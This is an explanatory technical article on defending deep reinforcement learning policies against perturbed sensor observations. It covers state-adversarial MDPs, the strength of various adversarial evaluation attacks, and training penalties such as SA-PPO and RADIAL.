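# Protecting deep reinforcement learning policies from perturbed observations: robust training compared with external anomaly detection

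## Perturbed observations and the two places to defend

Reinforcement learning trains a machine to make a series of decisions by trial and error. Training produces a policy, a function that maps an observation of the surroundings to an action or to probabilities over actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, so it can work from camera images or long lists of joint angles and speeds. Researchers have used such policies to play video games, steer vehicles and control robots.

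A policy chooses actions based only on its observations, which can be wrong. A range finder can misread, a gyroscope can drift, rain can blur a lens, or an attacker can tamper with the signal. When the policy is a neural network, a tiny error of this kind sometimes leads to a completely different action.

Engineers can defend against perturbed observations either within the policy or outside it. Robust training changes the policy so that errors in the observation affect its actions less. An external detector leaves the policy unchanged and scores incoming observations for abnormality. When the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the system can then "defer, intervene, or revert to a safe controller" (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026, *OOD-RL-Bench*). Surveys such as *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) list both among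 the standard defences.

### The control loop

At each time step t, the environment is in some state s. The policy receives an observation of the state and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and produces a reward r. If the policy observes the whole state, and the next state depends only on the current state and action, the setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. The discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

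Every action changes the state that the next observation describes, so a single wrong action can alter the rest of the episode. Mittag and colleagues consider this the main difference from image classification, where the classifier's output does not affect the next image.

Most experiments on this subject use one of a few kinds of policy. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the expected return from taking each available action now and acting well afterwards, then takes the action with the highest estimate. It suits small sets of discrete actions, such as joystick moves. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a policy that outputs action probabilities, which for a robot usually form a bell curve whose centre the network computes. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the method with a clipped training objective, so that no single update gains by moving the policy far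 from its previous version. Clipping limits how much the policy changes between updates, but not how far an action moves when the observation changes. Deterministic actor-critic methods, of which deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is the usual example, train an actor that outputs a single action, such as a set of motor torques, and a critic that estimates how good the action is.

### What counts as a perturbed observation

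An observation perturbation is a difference between the true state and what the policy receives. The environment still evolves from the true state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. Wrong coordinates do not change the car's actual position, but they can cause it to steer into a wall.

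Disturbances can also enter the loop elsewhere. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of robust training methods with a common set of tests, distinguishes six entry points: observations, actions, dynamics, rewards or costs, timing, and the look or meaning of the scene. A motor that delivers less torque than the policy commanded is a changed action, and a slippery floor is a change in dynamics. In both cases the policy's observations may still be correct. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) counts changed actions as changed dynamics too, because from the policy's side the same command now has a different effect. It leaves out changed rewards, since a trained policy no longer uses the reward. Poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a policy learns from, also happens during training. Here,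 an observation perturbation means one that reaches a policy after training.

Schott and colleagues point out that, under this definition, changed dynamics alter the rest of the episode directly, whereas a wrong observation alters it only if it changes the policy's action. For example, a distance reading that is 2 m off does no harm when the obstacle is 80 m away. Robust training works on this link between error and action. A detector that measures only the size of the error will raise some alarms over errors that would not have changed the action.

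Observation errors differ in how they change over time. Noise varies at random from one reading to the next, so an overestimate is as likely as not to be followed by an underestimate, and the policy has a chance to correct itself. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers Gaussian and uniform noise as the default options in its benchmark. A stuck, biased or drifting sensor can err in the same direction step after step, leaving the policy without that chance. In *Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control under Unknown Perturbations* (2025), a trained agent coped with gyroscope noise of 0.1 degrees per second, but it coped with gyroscope drift only when the parameter that sets the drift was reduced to 0.0001 degrees per second. The two parameters describe different processes, so the thousandfold gap does not measure relative tolerance, but greater sensitivity to drift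 is what one would expect, since drift errors build up.

Conditions can also shift while every sensor works as it should, as when the light changes or the camera goes out of focus. Chen and colleagues tested such shifts on a large robot policy that turns images and instructions into movements. At the strongest blur, the policy kept a third of its normal performance. A brightness change that altered the same frames about seven times as much barely affected the policy, so the size of a change is a poor predictor of how much harm it does. Some shifts, such as moving the goal, change the task as well as the image.

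Finally, an attacker may choose the error to do the most harm. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, use this case to separate security from safety, since an attacker who perturbs the sensors can make an agent collide even if its navigation policy is provably safe. Worst-case errors are useful to consider even without an attacker, because a policy that withstands the worst error of a given size also withstands noise, faults and changes of lighting within that size.

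### The budget and the state-adversarial MDP

An adversary who could replace observations with anything at all would make the problem hopeless, so Zhang and colleagues attach to each state s a set B(s) of states that the adversary may show in its place. In their experiments it contains everything within a distance ε of the truth:

B(s) = {ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε}

The ∞ means that the limit ε, called the perturbation budget, applies to each coordinate separately, so every pixel or joint angle may be off by up to ε at the same time. For Atari games they set ε to 1/255, which is one grey level of an ordinary digital image. For PPO policies controlling simulated walking robots they used 0.05 or 0.075 on normalised states.

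Adding B to an ordinary MDP gives the state-adversarial MDP, or SA-MDP. An adversary ν shows the policy a state ν(s) from B(s) in place of the true state s. The policy draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), but the environment still moves from the true state, according to p(s′ | s, a). A policy's worst-case value is its lowest expected return under any such adversary.

Older frameworks do not quite capture perturbed observations. A partially observable MDP gives each observation a fixed probability in each state, so it cannot represent errors chosen to exploit the policy. A robust MDP covers the worst case, but only in how the environment responds to actions. The policy still observes the true state, so this framework suits problems such as a robot whose limbs are heavier than in the simulator.

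Zhang and colleagues assume an adversary that follows a fixed rule based only on the current state. A drifting sensor violates this assumption, but the violation matters little when the policy is fixed and reacts only to the current observation. The adversary then faces an ordinary discounted MDP, in which a fixed rule based on the current state does as well as any more elaborate one. Drift that stays inside B(s) can therefore do no more harm than the worst fixed adversary, but sooner or later drift leaves B(s).

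The SA-MDP also lacks the guarantee, which ordinary MDPs have, that some deterministic policy is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state example in which the adversary misreports every state. The policy that would be optimal with true observations now always takes the wrong action and gets no reward, while a policy that acts at random gets some, because it ignores its observations. They prove that in some SA-MDPs no policy that reacts to the current observation by a fixed rule, the usual kind, is best in every state. They also bound the loss that the worst adversary can cause in terms of how much the action probabilities can change within B(s), and this bound is the starting point for training penalties. Schott and colleagues warn that if the set of allowed perturbations is extremely large, training eventually drives the policy towards the same random behaviour.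 A small ε therefore leaves many faults outside the allowed set, while a very large one trains the policy to disregard its sensors.

Research on such small budgets dates back to 2017 and began with Atari games. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked policies for four games, trained with three algorithms, using a gradient method that needs little compute. A budget of 0.001 per pixel often cut the score by half or more. This is about a quarter of one grey level, and the change disappears when the image is converted back to ordinary 8-bit encoding. When they capped the total change instead of the change per pixel, the best attack on a Pong policy drew a fake ball below the real one. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found that random noise of up to 0.02 hardly affected a Pong agent, whereas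 crafted perturbations succeeded at far lower levels. Retraining on perturbed frames gave their agent some resilience. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, perturbed observations in five games only when the policy strongly preferred one action. This reduced reward as much as attacking every step, with a quarter as many perturbed steps. By 2020, Zhang and colleagues found simple retraining mostly ineffective against stronger attacks.

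### A braking car

The two defences behave differently in the following example. A car brakes when the observed distance to the vehicle ahead is below 20 m. The last reading, 20.5 m, was correct, and the gap closes by 1.5 m per step, so the true distance is now 19 m. But the sensor reads 21 m, so the car does not brake when it should.

In the notation above, s = 19 and ν(s) = 21. A budget of ε = 2 m is just large enough to allow this error, since B(19) runs from 17 to 21. With this budget, an adversary can suppress braking at any true distance from 18 m up to 20 m and cause needless braking from 20 m up to 22 m. At other distances, the adversary cannot change the braking decision.

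A less sensitive policy might increase the braking force evenly, from nothing at 24 m to full force at 16 m. It would apply 62.5% of full force at 19 m and 37.5% at 21 m, so the faulty reading would reduce braking by a quarter of full force, whereas it removed all braking under the original policy. The less sensitive policy would perform worse when the sensor works, because it would brake at 22 m, where the original would not, and would apply only 87.5% of full force at 17 m.

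A detector would instead leave the abrupt policy unchanged and compare the reading with a prediction. From a distance of 20.5 m and a closing speed of 1.5 m per step, it predicts 19 m. The difference between the reading and the prediction, called the residual, is 2 m. With a threshold of 1 m, the detector raises an alarm, and the car can brake using the predicted value.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, built something similar for Atari games. Their model predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions. The policy processes both the predicted and received frames, and the detector raises an alarm if the two sets of action probabilities differ by more than a threshold. After an alarm, the agent acts on the predicted frame. Because this method compares actions, a 2 m error at 60 m would not trigger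 an alarm.

Small changes to the example favour one defence or the other. If the previous reading had also been 2 m too long, at 22.5 m, the prediction would be 21 m and the residual zero, so the detector would not raise an alarm, while the gentler policy would still brake at 37.5%. If the sensor jumped to 60 m, the gentler policy would not brake at all, but the residual would be 41 m and the detector would raise an alarm. If the vehicle ahead had really sped up, so that the true gap was 21 m, the detector would raise the same alarm even though the reading was correct.

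### What each defence needs and promises

Robust training requires access to the training process, including the simulator or data, the reward function and the computing time to train the policy. Developers must also choose the perturbation budget before knowing which errors will occur. The resulting protection is present at every step and does not depend on an alarm. The aim is to keep the attacked return close to the clean return for errors inside the budget. Some methods add a certificate, which is a proved lower bound on performance or a proof that the action cannot change. There is no such assurance for errors outside the budget. A robust policy also provides no warning when a sensor fails, so the gently braking car could run for weeks with a range finder that overestimates distances by 2 m.

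A detector can work without access to the policy's training, which matters to anyone who bought the policy, but it needs recordings of normal operation. The method in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) runs the trained policy on a real robot under normal conditions, keeps the camera images, and raises an alarm when a new image is too far from all of them. The detector also needs a threshold. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) set theirs on clean episodes separate from those that trained their detector. Lowering the threshold lets fewer hazards through but causes more needless stops. The detector then offers a statistical assurance, which consists of a false-alarm rate on data like the calibration data and a detection rate for disturbances that have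 been tried. This assurance may not hold against an attacker who knows about the detector, a case that Lin, Liu and colleagues exclude by assumption.

A detector only raises an alarm, so the system also needs a fallback that works from whatever state it is in at that moment. Stopping may be fine for a warehouse robot but dangerous for a car in the fast lane. The recordings of normal operation also come from one particular policy. Because a policy's actions help determine what it observes next, retraining it can make the old recordings unrepresentative. Anyone who adds robust training to a system that already has a detector may therefore have to fit and calibrate the detector again.

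## How worst-case robustness is measured

A robustness test perturbs a policy's observations within a budget and records the return under attack. The test covers only some of the adversaries that the budget allows, so its result can be far above the policy's worst-case value but, apart from sampling error, cannot be below it. A high score may therefore mean either that the policy is robust or that the tester missed the harmful perturbations.

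In 2020, Zhang and colleagues ran several tests on one undefended PPO policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward. The tests all had the same budget, which allowed each of the robot's 11 normalised observations to change by up to 0.075. The mean return was 3,168 with true observations and 2,915 under random noise, a loss of 8%. A gradient test that used a critic lowered it to 1,799, and the strongest test lowered it to 734. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for control with learned world models, points out that research on supervised learning had already shown that apparent robustness depends strongly on the test protocol.

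### The optimal adversary

Take a fixed policy π, and let V(s) be its expected discounted return from state s under the worst adversary. Zhang and colleagues prove that V satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The bracket holds the reward for one step plus the discounted worst-case value of the next state. The two sums average this over the policy's actions, given the shown state ŝ, and over the next states, given the true state s. The minimum selects the ŝ with the lowest total. To solve the equation, one can start from any guess for V, compute the right-hand side for every state, use the result as the new guess and repeat. Each round reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the guesses converge to the true worst-case values.

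This equation has the same form as the one for the best policy in an ordinary MDP, except that it takes a minimum over observations instead of a maximum over actions. Finding the worst perturbation is therefore a reinforcement learning problem too, with the policy as part of the adversary's environment. The adversary's action is the observation it shows the policy, the policy and the original environment together produce the next state, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's reward.

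A small example shows why the adversary has to plan ahead. Suppose it can show the policy either x or y in some state. If it shows x, the policy earns nothing now but reaches a state with a worst-case value of 10. If it shows y, the policy earns its usual reward of 1 but reaches a state with a worst-case value of 0. With γ = 0.9, the totals are 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for x and 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 for y. An adversary that minimises only the current reward shows x, so the policy's total is 9 instead of the 1 it would get under the optimal adversary.

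Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, applied this idea to a small grid of cells with a goal and several traps. The policy was a table that was optimal for true observations. An adversary that could report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one still sent the agent into a trap repeatedly. There was no neural network to misjudge an input, so smooth networks alone would not fix this kind of weakness.

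A computer can solve the equation exactly on a small grid. But Hopper's state is 11 continuous numbers, an Atari state is an image, and the tester usually does not know the transition probabilities. Practical tests therefore approximate the minimum, each by leaving out or estimating a different part of the equation.

### What each test looks for

The table compares six tests on undefended PPO policies for Hopper. The 2020 figures come from the experiment above. The later figures come from the 2021 paper, except the figure for the PA-AD test, which comes from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021). Each figure is a mean over 50 episodes, and the clean mean was about 3,167 in all three papers.

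| Test | What it looks for | What the tester needs | Return, 2020 | Return, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Nothing in particular | The budget | 2,915 | 2,101 |
| Critic | An observation that the critic from training rates badly | The policy and that critic | 1,799 | 1,464 |
| Maximal action difference (MAD) | The largest change of action | The policy | 1,505 | 1,410 |
| Robust Sarsa (RS) | The action that a newly trained critic rates lowest | The policy and episodes of it running | 779 | 794 |
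| SA-RL | The lowest return over the episode | The ability to run the policy | – | 636 |
| PA-AD | The lowest return over the episode | The policy and the ability to run it | – | 160 |

Testing with random noise involves no search for the minimum. It measures how a policy copes with ordinary sensor noise, but it is a poor guide to the worst case because random errors in many coordinates seldom line up in the harmful direction. The two noise figures also differ by about 800 for policies with the same clean mean, so comparing scores across papers is risky even when the tests share a name.

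The critic test follows the gradient of a value estimate kept from training. Ideally, the critic rates actions, and the tester looks for the observation whose resulting action is worst in the true state. PPO's critic rates only states, so the tester has to look for the observation with the lowest value, which need not lead to the worst action. Take the braking car from the previous section, with a true gap of 19 m and a budget of 2 m. The lowest-value reading is 17 m, but it makes the car brake. The harmful reading is 21 m, which makes the gap look safer. Even a critic that does rate actions may be badly trained or have gradients that do not guide the search, in which case the test fails because of a component that the policy does not use when it runs.

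MAD does not use a critic. It looks for the observation that changes the policy's action distribution most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution with fixed variance, this means shifting the mean as far as possible. The assumption is that the largest change does the most harm. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample on a grid. The routes to the best and the worst outcome pass through the same cell and leave it in the same direction, so an adversary that always changes the action there never brings about the worst outcome.

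RS runs the finished policy and trains a new critic to predict the return that follows each action. The tester then searches for the perturbed observation that makes the policy choose the action the critic rates lowest. Erratic ratings would misdirect this search, so the critic's training includes a penalty that keeps them steady under small changes in action. The ratings account for rewards after the current step, but the critic learns them from episodes with true observations. RS therefore estimates the harm of one wrong action followed by normal operation, and does not plan a series of errors that build on each other.

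SA-RL, the method of the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, uses the full equation. It trains a second neural network by reinforcement learning to choose the perturbations, rewarding it with the negative of the policy's reward. The tester doesn't need to know the policy's weights. On two other simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, RS reduced the returns of undefended policies to 268 and 489, and the robots barely moved. SA-RL made the robots move backwards and reduced the returns to −872 and −660.

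SA-RL has difficulty with images because its network must choose a value for every pixel. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one worst-case adversary always shifts the policy's action probabilities as far as the budget allows in some direction. Their method, PA-AD, therefore learns only the direction, and an optimisation at each step finds a perturbed observation that pushes the policy that way. In an Atari game, its network chooses among at most 18 actions. When both adversaries were trained for the same number of steps with a tiny budget of 0.0002 per pixel, a DQN policy for Pong still scored 20 out of 21 under SA-RL but −21, the lowest possible score, under PA-AD.

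Sun and colleagues say a test has an "optimal formulation" if every exact solution of its objective is an optimal adversary. SA-RL and PA-AD both meet this definition, while the step-by-step tests do not. But training may stop well short of an exact solution. On Ant, PA-AD lowered an undefended policy's return to −2,580, compared with −872 for SA-RL. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL was the stronger test, with a return of −660 compared with −356 for PA-AD.

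### How weak tests distort comparisons

A weak test can favour some defences over others. One example is SA-PPO, which adds to PPO a penalty on how far the action can change within the perturbation budget. In the 2020 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one version scored 3,704 on Hopper with true observations, 3,698 under the critic test and 3,443 under MAD, but only 1,236 under RS. It did well under MAD partly because MAD searches for the same kind of change that the penalty suppresses. The policy was still better than undefended PPO, but it would have seemed almost unaffected by perturbations if only the critic test had been used.

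Stronger attacks have repeatedly lowered published scores. In the 2021 experiments, where SA-RL was the strongest attack, SA-PPO's worst return on Ant was 2,511. Sun and colleagues applied PA-AD at the same budget and measured −1,296. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) concludes that early methods for keeping a policy's actions consistent were not robust enough against stronger attacks.

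The measured gap between two defences can depend on the attack used to test them. On HalfCheetah, a policy trained against a learned adversary scored 2,030 points higher than SA-PPO under the SA-RL attack, but only 64 points higher under PA-AD.

### A test with 2,328 adversaries

Learned adversaries are sensitive to their own training settings, such as the learning rate, so a single failed attack is weak evidence that a policy is robust. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 SA-RL adversaries and 30 RS critics for each policy and counted only the lowest return.

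In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou trained 2,328 adversaries for each combination of training method and environment, 1,296 with PA-AD, 600 with SA-RL and 432 with RS. Earlier studies that they cite used 30, 50 or 216. The paper describes each adversary as a separate configuration, but the search grids in its appendix contain 776 distinct settings, which make up the total when each is counted with three random seeds. Each adversary was tested against the policy for 1,000 episodes, in 20 batches of 50 with different seeds. The main score is the lowest return across the three families of test.

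One such sweep took about 1,382 CPU-hours, of which PA-AD used 935, SA-RL 275 and RS 172. Sweeps for eight training methods on three simulated robots took about 33,000 CPU-hours in total, not counting the tests used to choose which policies to report. Training one of the policies took only two to three hours. The policies had only two layers of 64 units, so few groups would have enough compute to run the same protocol on a large policy that works from images.

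Across the 24 combinations of method and robot, RS produced the lowest return in 13, SA-RL in 8 and PA-AD in 3. If the PA-AD and SA-RL adversaries had reached their optimum, RS could hardly have produced lower returns. Some of the margins are negligible, but one defended policy for the two-legged robot Walker2d kept a return of 543 under RS, 792 under SA-RL and 824 under PA-AD. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since the learned adversaries minimise mean return and the paper reports a different average. Still, the nearly 1,900 learned adversaries probably missed the worst case for some of these policies. Even this protocol gives only an upper limit on worst-case performance, whereas a certificate gives a lower limit. The protocol also tests policies alone, and testing a system with a detector requires adversaries that take the detector into account.

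### Training runs and the choice of policy

Two runs of the same training program with different random seeds can produce very different policies, because the initial weights, the exploration and the order of the data all involve chance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote".

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measures how the uncertainty in a mean score shrinks as seeds are added, using 20 training runs without attacks for each of eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On the hardest tasks, it still extended about 30% with ten seeds. A robustness score has another source of variation, because the adversaries' training also depends on chance.

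The "±" in robustness tables is usually the standard deviation between episodes of one policy, so in most tables it does not cover variation between training runs. A thousand episodes can give a very precise estimate of that policy's average return under one adversary, but they cannot show how a policy from another training run would perform.

The measured robustness therefore depends on which policy the researchers report. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained 11 DDPG policies for each setting and reported the one with the median attacked return. For PPO, they also plotted the spread over at least 15 runs. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies for each setting, ranked them with four tests that need less computation than SA-RL, and applied SA-RL only to the median policy. This saved a great deal of computation, but the median policy under the less demanding tests may not be the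 median under a strong one.

Andam and colleagues used three training seeds and a different selection rule. They chose candidates by clean return, discarded those that did badly against 40 RS adversaries, ran the full test on the rest and reported the best result. That result estimates what a developer could get by training many policies and testing them all, which takes a lot of computation, whereas a median estimates what someone would get from a typical training run. The best result is also likely to be somewhat too high, because choosing the highest return under attack favours policies whose adversaries happened to train badly.

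Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, showed how much such choices can matter in ordinary benchmarks, where 3 to 10 runs were usual. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. The algorithm CURL had a higher published score than the algorithm DER, but CURL's score was based on maximum scores. When the researchers evaluated DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result.

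They also compared ways of averaging scores. A few extreme scores can dominate a mean. The median across games is less affected by them, but it does not change even if the scores on nearly half the games drop to zero, and on this benchmark it needed 50 to 100 runs to become reliable. They recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For the eight scores 200, 900, 1,000, 1,000, 1,300, 1,500, 1,600 and 4,500, the mean is 1,500, the median 1,150 and the interquartile mean 1,200. Like the median, the interquartile mean is little affected by outliers, but it uses more of the data and so varies less between sets of runs.

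Each average still needs a confidence interval. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the observed scores with replacement and uses the spread of the resulting averages. It cannot make up for too few runs, and Agarwal and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow with three runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that studies comparing many methods on many tasks also need to correct for the number of comparisons, because some differences will look convincing by chance.

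The interquartile mean can hide failures in robustness tests. Agarwal and colleagues proposed it for combining scores across training runs and tasks, but Andam and colleagues apply it to the returns of episodes. Suppose an attacked robot earns 4,000 in each of 800 episodes and falls over at once, earning nothing, in the other 200. Its mean return is 3,200, but its interquartile mean is 4,000, because all the falls are in the lowest quarter of episodes, which the interquartile mean discards. The worst-case value in the equation above is an expected return, so the mean is the appropriate average. A plot of the share of episodes above each return, similar to the score distributions that Agarwal and colleagues recommend for runs and tasks, would also show how often the robot fell.

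## Training penalties that keep actions stable

An adversary gains little by perturbing the observations of a policy that takes nearly the same action at every observation within the perturbation budget. Robust regularisation tries to produce such a policy by adding a penalty to the training loss that grows when nearby observations lead to different actions. Training balances this penalty against return. The justification is a bound that Zhang and colleagues proved for the SA-MDP in 2020. It supports the general idea but is far too loose to guarantee much about policies trained in practice.

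### From the bound to a penalty

The bound measures a change in behaviour by total-variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. Suppose a policy can either brake or coast. If it brakes with probability 0.9 at the true state and 0.7 at the state it observes, the distance is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no action in common.

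Let D be the largest total-variation distance between the action distributions at any state and at any of its allowed neighbours. From every starting state,

clean return − worst-case return ≤ α × D

Zhang and colleagues gave the constant as α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] max|R|, where max|R| is the largest absolute reward for one step. In 2026, Andam and colleagues found that the proof had dropped a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from one of its terms. The corrected constant is

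α = 2 max|R| / (1 − γ)²

With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the constant rises from 19,802 to 20,000, so the mistake had little practical effect.

A rough argument shows where the 20,000 comes from. At each step, the perturbation changes the action with probability at most D. Discounted returns lie between −100 and 100, so the loss from a changed action onward is at most 200, even if the rest of the episode goes completely differently. The discounted number of steps at which the action can change is 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The total loss is therefore at most 100 × D × 200 = 20,000 × D.

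No policy can lose more than 200, so the bound is informative only when D is below 0.01. For a deterministic policy, D = 1 if any allowed perturbation changes its action in any state, and the bound on the loss is then 20,000. The bound is this loose because it covers the case where every changed action ruins the rest of the episode, whereas a walking robot usually recovers from one slightly wrong torque.

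No training program can check every state to compute D, so practical methods average over the states in the training data. Andam and colleagues prove that the corrected bound also holds for the average over states that the policy visits when it is not under attack. But the bound limits only the gap between the two returns. A policy that ignores its observations has no gap but usually a poor return, so the developer has to choose a weight, κ, for the penalty.

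### Penalties for PPO, DDPG and DQN

Zhang and colleagues derived a different penalty for each of the three kinds of policy.

For PPO on a robot, let μ(s) be the centre of the bell curve of actions and Σ its covariance, which is the same in every state. Total-variation distance is awkward to compute for most distributions, so SA-PPO uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which limits it: the distance is at most √(KL/2). Here the divergence is

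KL = ½ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

For each state in the training data, SA-PPO finds the largest divergence within B(s). It then adds κ times the sum of these values to the ordinary PPO loss. The budget starts near zero and grows to its full size during training. For a single action, the divergence is half the squared shift of the centre, measured in standard deviations, so a shift of 0.1 standard deviations gives a divergence of 0.005 and a distance of at most 0.05. The shift would have to stay below 2% of a standard deviation to bring this limit below 0.01, where the bound becomes informative.

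DDPG's actor outputs a single action, so the total-variation distance is 1 whenever two actions differ at all. SA-DDPG avoids this by treating the action as if it had a little Gaussian noise added. For small changes, the total-variation distance is then proportional to the ordinary distance between the two actions, ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖. The penalty is the largest value of ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖ for any ŝ in B(s), summed over the batch.

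For a DQN, all that matters is whether another action can overtake the one with the highest estimated return, Q. If a* is the best action at the true state, the SA-DQN penalty for that state is

max{ max over ŝ in B(s) of [ max over a ≠ a* of Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c }

The term in square brackets is the estimated value of the best alternative action minus that of a* at the given observation. Suppose the estimates are 5 for braking and 3 for coasting at the true state, but 4.2 and 4.5 at the worst allowed observation. The term is then 0.3, and the car coasts when it should brake. Training lowers this number until the estimate for braking exceeds the estimate for coasting by c at the worst observation. The penalty is then constant and no longer affects the network.

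### Finding the worst nearby observation

Each of these penalties contains a maximum over B(s), which the training program must recompute as the network changes. For SA-PPO, ordinary gradient ascent fails if it starts from the true observation, because the change in action is at its minimum of zero there, so the gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues offer two solutions.

Langevin dynamics adds random noise to each gradient step, which moves the search away from the starting point. Ten steps were enough in the experiments. The search ends at a real perturbation, but a worse one may exist, so training can suppress the action changes the search finds and leave others in place.

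Convex relaxation instead computes an upper bound on the true maximum. Nonlinear activation functions make the exact maximum hard to compute, so the relaxation replaces the curve of each one with a simple convex region that contains it. The maximum over this larger set is easy to compute, and lowering it also limits the true maximum. The same calculation can certify individual actions.

Interval bound propagation, the relaxation that requires the least computation, calculates only a lower and an upper bound for each unit in the network. If two hidden units both equal the input x and the output is their difference, the output is always zero. But when x can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, the method gives the output a range of −2 to 2, because it ignores how the units vary together. Training with such a bound penalizes the network for changes that no perturbation can cause. Zhang and colleagues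 therefore used a tighter relaxation, which takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network.

SA-PPO had higher returns under attack when trained with Langevin steps than with relaxation on all three robots tested. For SA-DQN, relaxation was at least as good as a gradient search on all four Atari games, and on RoadRunner its score under attack was 44,732, compared with 20,402 for the gradient search.

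### The 2020 results

The table gives some of the 2020 results. Each cell shows the clean return, then the lowest return under the attacks that Zhang and colleagues used. The defended policy was trained with Langevin steps for the robots and with convex relaxation for the games.

| Task and algorithm | Undefended | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, PPO | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
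| Ant, DDPG | 1,487 / 142 | 2,186 / 2,007 |
| BankHeist, DQN | 1,308 / 56 | 1,235 / 1,232 |
| Freeway, DQN | 34 / 0 | 30 / 30 |

These were large improvements at a time when simply training on perturbed observations mostly failed. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot with 376 numbers in its observation, the penalty also raised the clean return by about a quarter. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a robust objective can help with hard training problems even without an adversary. On Freeway, the penalty lowered the clean score by 12%.

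None of these attacks used a trained adversary, which later lowered SA-PPO's scores on other robots, so the Humanoid figure of 6,074 is best read as the score under only the attacks tested in 2020.

### Weighing the harm of a wrong action

The SA penalties depend on how much the action changes, regardless of how much the change hurts performance. In Pong, moving the paddle the wrong way hardly matters while the ball is at the far end of the screen. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced RADIAL, which takes the effect on performance into account.

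For a DQN, RADIAL uses interval bound propagation to compute the lowest and highest estimate that each action can have within the budget. If a is the action taken and y is an alternative with a lower estimate, the penalty for y is

[Q(a) − Q(y)] × max{0, highest Q(y) − lowest Q(a) + η}

where η is half of Q(a) − Q(y). Suppose Q(a) is 10 and never falls below 8 within the budget. An alternative with an estimate of 6 that can rise to 7 cannot overtake a, but its margin is too small. Its penalty is 4 × (7 − 8 + 2) = 4. Another alternative has an estimate of 9.9 and can rise to 11, so it may well overtake a. Its penalty is only 0.1 × (11 − 8 + 0.05), or about 0.3, because taking it would cost almost nothing. The SA-DQN penalty would push much harder against the second alternative than the first.

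The PPO version of RADIAL uses each action's advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. RADIAL takes the lowest probability within the perturbation budget for actions with a positive advantage and the highest for actions with a negative one. It puts these probabilities into the usual PPO loss, so training makes good actions more likely and bad actions less likely even at the worst allowed observation.

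Oikarinen and colleagues trained their RADIAL policies for Atari with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and tested them with budgets up to 5/255. At the largest budget, RADIAL scored 23,820 on RoadRunner, compared with 3,350 for SA-DQN. RADIAL took 17 hours to train, compared with 35 for SA-DQN. But the attack was a gradient search that tried to change the policy's action whether or not the new action was worse. It sometimes raised the score, which the researchers took as a sign that the attack was weak.

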